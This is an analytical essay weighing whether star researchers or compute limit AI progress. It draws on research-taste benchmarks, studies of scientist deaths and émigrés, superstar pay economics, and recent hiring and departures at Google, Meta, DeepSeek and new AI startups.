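Researchers have only recently begun to measure taste directly, mostly to test AI systems, but the results also bear on people. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by AI models, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their judgements. At first, their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, and counting only strongly held judgements, agreement rose to 68%. A post about the benchmark, *TASTE*, reports that agreement on judgements held with medium or weak confidence stayed near chance even after discussion.

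Anthropic estimates that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals it kept. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

These results should worry anyone who hires on a reputation for taste, because they suggest that experts often can't recognise a good proposal, or at least can't agree on it. But agreement is a poor measure of the kind of taste that premise 2 is about. A researcher with exceptional judgement would sometimes correctly favour a proposal that colleagues dismissed, and this would be scored as a mistake in a test of agreement.

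Other benchmarks use results instead of opinions. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations after publication, so it measures taste as the ability to predict which approaches other researchers will take up. This rewards knowing what will be popular as well as what is correct. *TasteVal* (October 2026) includes a test closer to daily work in a lab. An AI model reads a description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments and their scores, and predicts the new experiment's score. The test covers 1,173 experiments. *TasteVal* treats prediction as part of taste because someone who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to get it. Some error is unavoidable, since two correct ways of coding the same experiment can give different scores.

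A test like this could show how much researchers differ if enough people from frontier labs took it. It still wouldn't measure how well they choose a research programme, where the results come years later and there is no score to predict. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of RE-Bench, an older set of research tasks from the evaluation group METR. Its tasks are small and self-contained, such as adjusting a 2019 language model, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and many people.

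### Ortega and Newton

Sociologists of science have long argued over a more general form of premise 2. The Ortega hypothesis, that science advances through the work of many ordinary scientists, is named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in 1930 that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) compares the idea to an iceberg, whose tip needs the mass beneath it. The paper calls the opposite view the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

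In 1972, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's view by looking at whose work physicists cited. They found that even papers of minor importance drew disproportionately on a small group of eminent scientists. They concluded that most physicists contributed little to later discoveries, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

Bornmann and his co-authors repeated the test on a much larger scale, with the papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences and all the papers that these cited. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should refer equally often to work of medium impact. Instead, in every field, highly cited papers referred to other highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. Bornmann's team took this as support for Newton, as long as citations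 are a fair measure of impact.

Citations probably exaggerate how much the most-cited researchers contribute. When a famous and an unknown scientist do similar work, the famous one gets most of the credit, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the *Matthew effect*. CSET reports that well-connected researchers tend to cite one another, and that in one model of citation networks, men and researchers at elite institutions received more citations than others. Heads of large groups also collect citations for their students' work. And scientists seldom cite the people who cleaned the data, maintained the software or showed that a tempting idea fails. This is a serious omission in AI, because such work takes up much of a lab's time.

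Citations can also understate how much the top few researchers contribute. Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher whose idea improved a leading model may not have published a paper on it.

Even accurate citation counts would not justify the Coles' suggestion that fewer scientists would be enough. Nobody can tell in advance which students will become eminent, and a smaller field would have fewer students to choose from. This matters less to a frontier lab, which hires people who already have a record. A lab might do well with a small staff of proven researchers and still depend on a large outside field to produce them.

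### Discoveries that were coming anyway

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection. Merton argued in 1961 that such *multiple discoveries* are the norm in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person look unique only because others stopped working on them when they heard the news. If that is true of AI, the particular researcher who finds an idea is not the constraint on finding it, however brilliant they are.

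Merton still considered great scientists important. He noted that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, meaning discoveries that other scientists also made independently. Some 30 other scientists were involved in total. Kelvin was replaceable in each case, but it took many capable people to replace him in all of them. On this view, a genius is worth many ordinary scientists, and a field with enough ordinary scientists can do without the genius.

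The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a good test. Eight researchers at Google published it in June 2017. Earlier language systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words at once, which made it much easier to train on many chips. It relies on *attention*, which lets the network learn which other words matter to each word. A group in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that also combined attention with parallel processing, though with a different design.

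Other groups had the transformer's main ingredients and the same goal, and at least one had a rival that worked. None of them published the transformer at the time, so it was not strictly a multiple discovery. Still, it seems unlikely that the field would have taken ten more years to find something as good. A delay of a year or two is more plausible, though this is a guess.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent case. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model by November, then published R1 and much of its method in January 2025. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 suggests that no single group was indispensable. DeepSeek had also published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview.

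However, the short gap between o1 and R1 makes the discovery look easier than it was. OpenAI did not publish its method, but rivals learned from its announcement that training a model to reason by trial and error worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. Researchers who know that an approach works can skip much of the search. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that his team was convinced the general direction was promising, but that the path was never clear and the work took years. DeepSeek might have needed much longer without o1 as proof.

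Defenders of premise 2 can accept all this and reply that delay still matters, because their claim is about the speed of progress. How much the field slows depends on whether the delays add up. Suppose progress needs five ideas, each of which builds on the one before, and each takes two years with the best researchers and three years without them. All five then take 10 years with them and 15 without. If other groups can instead work on all five ideas at once, losing the best researchers delays progress by one year in total.

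AI has shown some of both patterns. Reasoning models had to be built on capable language models, which in turn needed the transformer or something like it. But they also needed far more chips and data than anyone had used for language in 2017. If the transformer had arrived two years later, the supply of chips and data would have kept growing in the meantime, and the field might have made up part of the lost time.

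## What very high pay shows, and what it does not

A company that gets an idea a year before its rivals can make a great deal of money from it, even if the field would soon have found it anyway. This complicates the most common evidence that researchers are the binding constraint, which is how much companies pay them. Sequoia's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an investor's essay from mid-2025, calls talent the new bottleneck now that compute is more abundant, and compares star researchers' contracts to those of professional athletes. Pay of hundreds of millions of dollars suggests that such researchers are hard to find. But the price a company pays for a researcher can differ greatly from the shadow price, which is how much one more researcher would add to the field's progress.

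### Reported and confirmed figures

The best-known figure comes from Meta's rival OpenAI. In June 2025 Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay, and that none of his best people had accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta that month with two colleagues, said it was "fake news" that he was getting such a sum, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) reported. Bosworth, Meta's CTO, called Altman's remarks "dishonest", but according to The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025), he confirmed very large offers for a few senior people. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, recounts that Ben Mann,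 a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real and thought them cheap compared with the value a company could create.

Meta disputes most of the larger figures. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, but a Meta spokesman called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for a value of up to $1.5 billion, if Tulloch earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor* reports that the offer covered six years and that Meta said at the time that the published figures were wrong. Tulloch turned the offer down, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and left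 in September 2026.

Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, reportedly got more than $200 million from Meta. He moved to OpenAI seven months later on undisclosed terms, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). For comparison, Fortune (2025) put the pay of Meta's research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year, with a median of about $400,000.

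In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who wrote the transformer paper with seven others. Google also got some of his colleagues and a licence to the technology of Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded, so the figure is not the price of one man, though people often quote it that way. The companies announced the deal without giving a price.

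Reported pay in China is much lower. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts annual pay for elite specialists at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026) puts it at more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for the few people at the top of each company's model team. Neither figure comes from an employer.

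The Wall Street Journal found from financial documents that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That totals about $6 billion, enough to pay 200 stars $30 million each. This is some evidence against the idea that only a few stars matter, although generous grants also stop ordinary staff from leaving.

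### The superstar effect

A very large gap in pay can come from a small gap in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this *superstar effect* in 1981 with two conditions. One person's work must be able to reach a large market, and lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* illustrates both with music. Hearing several mediocre singers in a row doesn't add up to hearing one outstanding performance, and once people could buy recordings of Enrico Caruso, they no longer had to settle for the best singer in town.

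Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's formal model does not strictly need the second condition, poor substitution, because more talented people can earn more simply by producing more. Poor substitution helps explain why their rate of pay also climbs so steeply. That matters for AI researchers because they mostly sell their time to one employer.

Epoch AI applied the idea to AI researchers in May 2026. A handful of models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Epoch AI uses the example of the lab with ten experiments to argue that quantity doesn't easily replace quality. It roughly estimates that yearly pay runs from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar, and argues that large differences in pay would appear even if the superstar were only slightly better.

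Sequoia thinks researchers are expensive because compute has become abundant. Epoch AI thinks they are expensive partly because compute is scarce and labs need good researchers to avoid wasting it on poor experiments. High salaries are consistent with both explanations, but researchers are a tighter constraint than compute only in Sequoia's.

High pay suggests that labs recognise few people as exceptional. Epoch AI notes that if a lab already had many superstars, one more might add little and earn less.

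### A 2% lead

Suppose two labs compete for a market that yields $10 billion a year in profit. One lab's model will be 2% better than the other's, and each lab has an even chance of being the one ahead. Most customers want the better model, so the leading lab makes $8 billion a year and the other makes $2 billion. Each lab's expected profit is therefore $5 billion a year.

A very good researcher earns $3 million a year. A star asks for $30 million, and would raise a lab's chance of leading from 50% to 51%. The lab that hires the star can expect

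0.51 × $8 billion + 0.49 × $2 billion = $5.06 billion

which is $60 million more than before, for an extra $27 million in salary. Ten times the pay is a bargain, although the star has changed the odds by only one percentage point.

Suppose instead that customers split between the models in proportion to quality. The better model gets 50.5% of the market, and leading is worth only $99 million more than trailing. One extra percentage point of probability is then worth about $1 million, and no sensible lab would pay the star $30 million. The star's ability is the same in both cases, so the difference in pay comes entirely from how customers choose.

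### Sourbut's argument

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, uses this kind of reasoning to defend the view that compute is the main limit on AI progress. He starts from two common readings of high pay, either that labs would gain a lot from more good researchers or that the best researchers are many times more productive than the rest. He finds the second more natural because labs still employ fairly few people.

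But he prefers a third explanation, which is that even a small lead over rivals raises profit very sharply. The first lab to release a model that nobody can match earns a high margin until rivals catch up, and keeps some of its customers after that. Research taste varies fairly smoothly, and adding researchers who work in parallel soon helps little, or even does harm if their taste is worse. Labs therefore bid fiercely for the few people whose good taste is visible to outsiders, even though those people speed up research only modestly.

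Sourbut points out that the price of using a given level of AI falls very quickly, as one would expect if only the newest models earned much. He concedes that cheaper ways of running models would have the same effect. He also thinks his account explains why a few new competitors appear each year, given enough capital. The new competitors are weaker evidence than they seem, because leading researchers founded some of them, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and these companies advertise their talent.

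His explanation of pay is convincing, but it doesn't show that compute is the limit. A steep reward for leading raises what a lab will pay for anything that helps it lead, including chips. If star researchers made no difference, labs would be wasting their money on them however steep the reward was.

### What else the money buys

Researchers who change employer take with them what they learned from expensive experiments. People in Chinese labs call this knowledge the "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻. It includes how large to make a model, how to mix the training data and which tricks work. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million, so a researcher who warns a new employer about one dead end can save it a year's salary. One headhunter estimates that 200 people in China can lead large-scale training. But a second person with the same recipe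 is worth much less to a lab than the first, and the recipe loses value as it spreads. Pay for secrets is therefore a poor measure of what the lab would gain from more research ability.

Researchers can also save compute directly. At a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, a researcher who made it 0.3% more productive would save enough to cover a $30 million salary, so high spending on compute is itself a reason for high pay.

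Some of the pay that the press reports for researchers is for leading people, though not necessarily for commercial leadership. Epoch AI notes that many top researchers run teams, and that Noam Brown recently described himself as a manager. Pang ran a large group at Apple.

A company may also pay to keep someone from a rival. 宁 argues that buyers base their offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, and that the premium attaches to whichever position is currently the bottleneck. If the bottleneck moves to another position, so does the premium, even if the person is as able as before. In the two-lab example, a star who joined the rival would cut the first lab's chance of leading to 49% and its expected profit to $4.94 billion. Hiring the star instead is worth $120 million to the first lab, half of which comes from keeping the star from the rival.

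### The same reasoning for executives

Very high pay does not prove that researchers are the binding constraint, because some executives receive it too. Clayton Magouyrk, co-chief executive of the software company Oracle, earned $627.5 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. That figure, from a regulatory filing, is about three times Pang's reported package.

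Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made $18 million that year, less than the $22.8 million average for the heads of America's 500 largest listed companies. This doesn't show that Anthropic can easily replace him, because founders get most of their wealth from their shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven, who include scientists as well as the chief executive and the president, hold almost identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes a deliberate policy of equal pay. Because the stakes are so similar, they don't show which founder the company needs most.

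Anthropic gave its finance chief, Krishna Rao, 14 million options at $1.30 a share when it hired him in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the share price at $17.66 at the end of 2025, so the options had gained about $229 million, roughly what Meta reportedly promised Pang. Most of that gain reflects Anthropic's growth after Rao joined, so it isn't comparable with an offer. Still, nobody takes his gain as evidence that a shortage of finance chiefs limits AI progress.

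Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, showed how little talent such pay might require. In their model, a better chief executive raises a firm's value by a percentage, so the largest firms gain most from talent and outbid the rest for it. They estimated what the 250th-largest American firm would gain if it could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one, at no extra salary:

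gain as a share of firm value = (αγ/β − 1) × (1 − n^−β) × w/S

Here n is 250, w is the typical pay of $8.34 million, and S is the firm's value of $25 billion. α describes how quickly firm size falls with rank, γ describes how a chief executive's effect grows with firm size, and β describes how talent is spread near the top. If α and γ are 1 and β is 2/3, the result is 0.016% of the firm's value, or about $4 million. Yet in the same model the best chief executive earns 530% more than the 250th.

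Gabaix and Landier infer talent from pay, assuming that companies compete sensibly for executives. If executives instead influence the boards that set their pay, the calculation fails. It also captures only the differences in talent that companies can see, and Gabaix and Landier expect the true differences to be larger. The theory fit later data well. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that pay fell by 28% when firm value fell by 17% in 2007–2009, then rose by 22% when firm value rose by 19%. The theory is a poor fit for the decades before 1970, when executive pay hardly changed.

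The same arithmetic works for researchers. Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion in June 2025, so even the reported $1.5 billion offer to Tulloch would have paid for itself if he raised the company's value by about 0.08%. A small percentage increase in a huge company's value can justify almost any salary for a scientist or a chief executive, so we can't tell from pay which of them is the tighter constraint.

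Pay raises at one company can also spread to others. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if a tenth of firms decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as similar firms do, the pay of all chief executives roughly doubles. OpenAI raised pay after losing staff to Meta. So high salaries across the industry may partly reflect one company's hurry to catch up.

### Worth to a company and worth to the field

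A confirmed offer shows that one company expected a person to be worth at least that much to it at the time. The value to the field may be far smaller. In the two-lab example, one model always ends up 2% ahead, and the star only changes which lab has it. That lab gains $60 million, but the field gains nothing because the best model is no better than it would have been. Epoch AI compares such spending to that of high-frequency traders, who pay huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster, with almost no benefit to society.

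Real hiring is rarely so one-sided, since a researcher may get more done at a lab with more compute, and a recipe that spreads can improve everyone's models. Researchers can also be worth more to the field than to their employer. The transformer's eight authors were worth much more to the field, because Google published their work and its competitors built businesses on it.

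## What happens when leading researchers leave or arrive

A more direct test than pay is whether research slows when strong researchers leave and speeds up when they arrive. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper have now left Google. But researchers choose when to leave, and that choice may depend on how the research is going. Economists studying other sciences have therefore looked for departures and arrivals unrelated to its progress, such as sudden deaths.

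### When a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed 5,267 medical school co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The 112 were in about the top 5% of their profession by measures such as funding, citations and prizes. The economists matched nearly every co-author with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive. They then compared each pair's publications before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

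The co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% after the star's death and showed no sign of recovering, though the loss became statistically clear only after three or four years. Across 47 people, a fall of that size adds up to the work of two to four average co-authors, and the star's own future papers are lost as well.

Azoulay and his colleagues tried to find out what the star had been providing. The losses were larger among co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and among co-authors of the most cited stars. The closest and most recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference could have been chance. They should have suffered most if the star had been providing skill on a shared project. Co-authors of stars with ties to grant panels didn't suffer more than others, as they should have if the star had been providing access to money. The economists concluded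 that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. This is good support for premise 2, at least for the people around a star.

The field as a whole may do better. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 star scientists and looked at everyone who published in their specialities, including people who had never worked with them. They used software to group papers by topic, left out the stars' own papers, and compared each speciality with similar ones whose star had lived.

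Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these specialities, so total output rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. After five years, the extra papers from non-collaborators fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

Many of the extra papers came from scientists who had worked in other fields. Their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited, drew on more recent research, and mostly did not build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. They found little evidence that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out, though fewer newcomers arrived where the star's surviving collaborators had such influence.

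A lab that loses its best researcher is like the star's co-authors, and may suffer for years. The AI field is more like the star's speciality, which may lose nothing, or even gain if the star had discouraged other approaches. Premise 2 can therefore be true of each lab but false of AI as a whole.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences in which equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do all the work, as in particle physics. Frontier AI is much closer to particle physics than to biology. A biologist with an ordinary grant can move into a new speciality, but someone with a new idea for training language models needs a company to provide thousands of chips. When a star leaves a frontier lab, colleagues who already have access to chips are best placed to take over, but in biology the star's former colleagues were the ones who did worse.

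### Scientists and buildings

Unlike the two studies of deaths, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares researchers with another input, university buildings. It studies German and Austrian universities, which lost both. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, about 15% of the total, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some universities and missed others completely.

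Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies) in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings to bombing lowered it by 0.05. The loss of star scientists did the most damage. In his summary of the work, *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), Waldinger adds that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less almost 50 years later.

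Waldinger's comparison comes close to measuring which constraint binds, because it compares the effects of equal percentage changes in two inputs. But both changes are losses, which, as with Altman's firing, don't show how much an addition would have helped. Buildings are also a poor stand-in for compute, because a theoretical physicist in the 1930s could keep working in a borrowed room, while an AI researcher can't run experiments without chips. Waldinger notes that science has come to depend much more on expensive equipment, and that it is unclear how far his results apply today.

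In other research, Waldinger found that colleagues who stayed behind in Germany did not become less productive when the stars left, though the stars' doctoral students did suffer, according to Borjas and Doran in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. This can be reconciled with the losses in *Superstar Extinction*, where only about 12% of the co-authors worked at the same institution as the star, and the damage was greatest among people who shared the star's topics. If AI labs are similar, a departure should hurt the team pursuing that researcher's approach, wherever its members work, much more than the rest of the company.

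### When stars arrive

Borjas and Doran's paper is mainly about the opposite event, a sudden arrival of excellent researchers. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008 these 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for American mathematicians already active. Decades of isolation had led Soviet mathematicians to specialise in different branches from Americans, so Americans in some branches suddenly had many brilliant new colleagues and competitors, while those in others had almost none.

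The Americans whose research overlapped most with the newcomers' published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose interests matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published about two fewer papers over the period, a loss of around a third of the average American's output. Few Americans came close to a perfect match, so the typical loss was much smaller.

The effect on total output is more relevant here. Borjas and Doran calculated that American mathematics would have produced about 7,548 papers a year without the Soviet arrivals. With them, it produced 7,831, including their own papers. The difference is small and not statistically significant. Citations also rose slightly, but this too could have been chance.

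The reason seems to be that the number of research jobs hardly changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the full-time mathematics staff of American universities that award doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147. Émigrés took some of these jobs, and many of the Americans they displaced moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Jobs were the binding constraint, so the arrival of better mathematicians mostly changed who held them.

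Counting papers probably understates what the newcomers contributed. Journals have limited space, so the number of papers can't rise much however good the mathematicians are. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the New York Times in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. A Soviet visitor knew of work that finally gave him a way to approach it. Doctoral students supervised by émigrés also went on to publish more than other students at the same universities.

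An AI lab with a fixed supply of chips is in a similar position to those mathematics departments. If it hires a star and gives that person 10,000 chips, somebody else has 10,000 fewer, and the lab gains only the difference between what the two would have done with them. But labs can expand faster than universities, and investors may provide more money because the star has joined. A lab could therefore gain more from a new arrival than American mathematics did, and some of that gain would come from chips bought with the extra money.

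The closest evidence from business comes from *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which traced some 22,000 former students and postdoctoral researchers of about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists into jobs in the United States. After hiring these people, companies produced 8 to 13% more from the same labour and capital, and the effect grew over time. Earlier research had found no significant gain from hiring AI workers in general, so the gain may come from elite training.

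But a company that hires an elite graduate is usually investing in AI in other ways too, and Baviskar and colleagues call their results preliminary. Most of these companies use AI rather than advance it, and the graduates spread across many industries instead of gathering in the largest technology firms. The results therefore support the claim that experts help ordinary businesses apply known methods more than the claim that capable researchers determine how fast frontier AI advances.

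### Google

All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. Google trailed OpenAI that year, which fits the idea that it had lost people it couldn't replace. But by 2025 its Gemini models were among the best in the world, and only one of the eight had returned: Noam Shazeer, who came back in 2024 to help lead work on Gemini. His return could explain the recovery, but Google had also merged its two main AI research groups in 2023 and installed far more of the AI chips it designs itself. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

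In the summer of 2026 Google lost several more leading researchers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, left in June, and Shazeer left again the same month. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* counted both among the "seminal names" who had switched sides that year, and reported that Google had lost people and "fallen flat" on coding. On 5 August Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, announced that he was leaving after 27 years. He took three senior researchers with him to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering.

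The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that news of Dean's departure reduced the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) during the day's trading. This evidence has the same weakness as evidence from pay, because a share price reflects one company's expected profit, not the field's progress. Some investors may also have taken the departure as a sign that Dean knew of problems inside the company. The fall could also have had other causes, or partly reversed the next day.

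Google's record after losing staff is mixed. It delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, partly because of low morale and the loss of staff, according to an Axios report that 凤凰网 cites. It then shelved the model, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), while continuing to update its smaller Flash models. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), initially with restricted access.

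Neither the shelved model nor the new frontier model that came eight weeks after Dean's announcement is strong evidence, though the first suggests that researchers are the binding constraint and the second suggests that they aren't. Such models take many months to develop, and Dean and Shazeer were probably at Google for much of the work on both. In biology, the harm from losing a star took three or four years to show, perhaps because colleagues were still working on the star's last ideas. AI moves faster than biology, but the models Google trains in 2027 will be much better evidence than anything it released in 2026.

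Dean's group told Wired, in remarks quoted by 凤凰网, that fundamental change at a large company always means overcoming a lot of inertia. This complaint about how companies are run suggests that Google was getting less from its researchers than it could have. Google tried to keep the group and failed. It now plans to invest in the group's company, Discovery Loop, and sell it computing power, so the founders still need Google's chips even though they no longer work under its management.

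### Meta

Meta is the best-known example of a company bringing in researchers. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, lagged behind rivals on reasoning. That June it began its hiring campaign and brought in Alexandr Wang, who had co-founded and run the data company Scale AI. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios reported was the first Meta model developed under Wang. Ten months is a short time to assemble a team and produce a model, so at first sight this looks like strong support for premise 2.

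However, Meta changed almost everything at once. It committed an enormous sum to infrastructure, and Zuckerberg got personally involved. Wang is known more as a founder and executive than as a researcher, so those who think leadership is the binding constraint can equally cite the case as evidence. The new staff also brought methods from OpenAI, Google and Apple, which can help a lab catch up without speeding up progress at the frontier.

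Meta's models would probably have improved somewhat even if it had hired nobody, because chips got better during those months and other labs published useful methods. Regression to the mean can also make hiring look more effective than it was. Suppose the quality of a lab's models depends partly on luck, and the lab hires heavily whenever a model turns out unusually badly. The next model will be better on average because equally bad luck is unlikely to recur, and the lab will credit the new staff even if they made no difference.

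The hiring also didn't put Meta ahead. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. Release dates are an imperfect guide to a lab's progress, though. That month Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

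The hiring probably helped Meta catch up, but the record can't show whether it mattered more than the chips or the change in leadership.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became widely known for V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, and then lost several researchers who had helped build its models. According to 凤凰网, the departures since the second half of 2025 include Wang Bingxuan, a core author of its first language model, who went to Tencent. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to V3, joined Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, a main author of R1, joined ByteDance.

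DeepSeek still released V4 in 2026. The technical report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left. Those ten are listed because they contributed to V4, so its release is weak evidence that the company could manage without them. As with Google, the next generation will be a better test.

Model scores since then are at most suggestive evidence that a company's lead moves with its researchers. VentureBeat's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Xiaomi, which had hired Luo, claims 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. But labs usually build Flash models for speed and low cost, so these scores don't compare each company's best models. Two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44 in the comparison that Xiaomi cites, and their makers hired none of the three researchers above.

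DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's biggest risk was keeping the team stable, and that if he could do that, he was certain to achieve AGI. Money and resources were not a problem, he said, and everything else was easy to obtain. Few heads of AI companies have endorsed premises 2 and 3 so plainly. His view has changed since a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in which he said the problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

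Liang also had a reason to flatter his staff, since he was trying to keep them. His solution was partly financial. He said the risk of losing them had eased considerably after DeepSeek's recent fundraising, because employees now held a good number of share options. If money can keep a team together, some of what looks like a shortage of researchers is a shortage of capital, at least for a company with richer rivals.

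### Famous founders

Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence are close to a test of what star researchers can do without an established company. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. Verdict reports that it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $32 billion within about a year, also without a product.

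Investors in China have been just as willing to back famous researchers. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Two months later, investors valued the company he was starting at $2 billion, though it had no revenue, product or public name, according to 凤凰网. These cases support the part of premise 3 that concerns money, since they show that famous researchers can raise billions on their reputations. They are weak evidence of how easily an unknown researcher could do the same.

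The two American companies had achieved much less technically. By January 2026 Thinking Machines had released one product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt existing language models to their own needs. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing. Both had also lost founders. Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025. Meta had reportedly tried to buy each company before hiring one of its founders.

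This evidence doesn't justify calling either company a failure. Thinking Machines was less than a year old. Safe Superintelligence announced at the start that its first product would be safe superintelligence itself, so having no earlier product is part of its plan. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, took about two years to release its first Claude model and is now one of the leading labs.

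Compute is another possible explanation for the slow start. Meta's infrastructure commitment was at least 50 times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised. Sutskever disputes that such a gap is decisive. He told Patel in 2025 that the large labs use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in research compute is much smaller than the gap in total compute. If he is right, his own company should be able to produce important results without a large lab's budget, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge.

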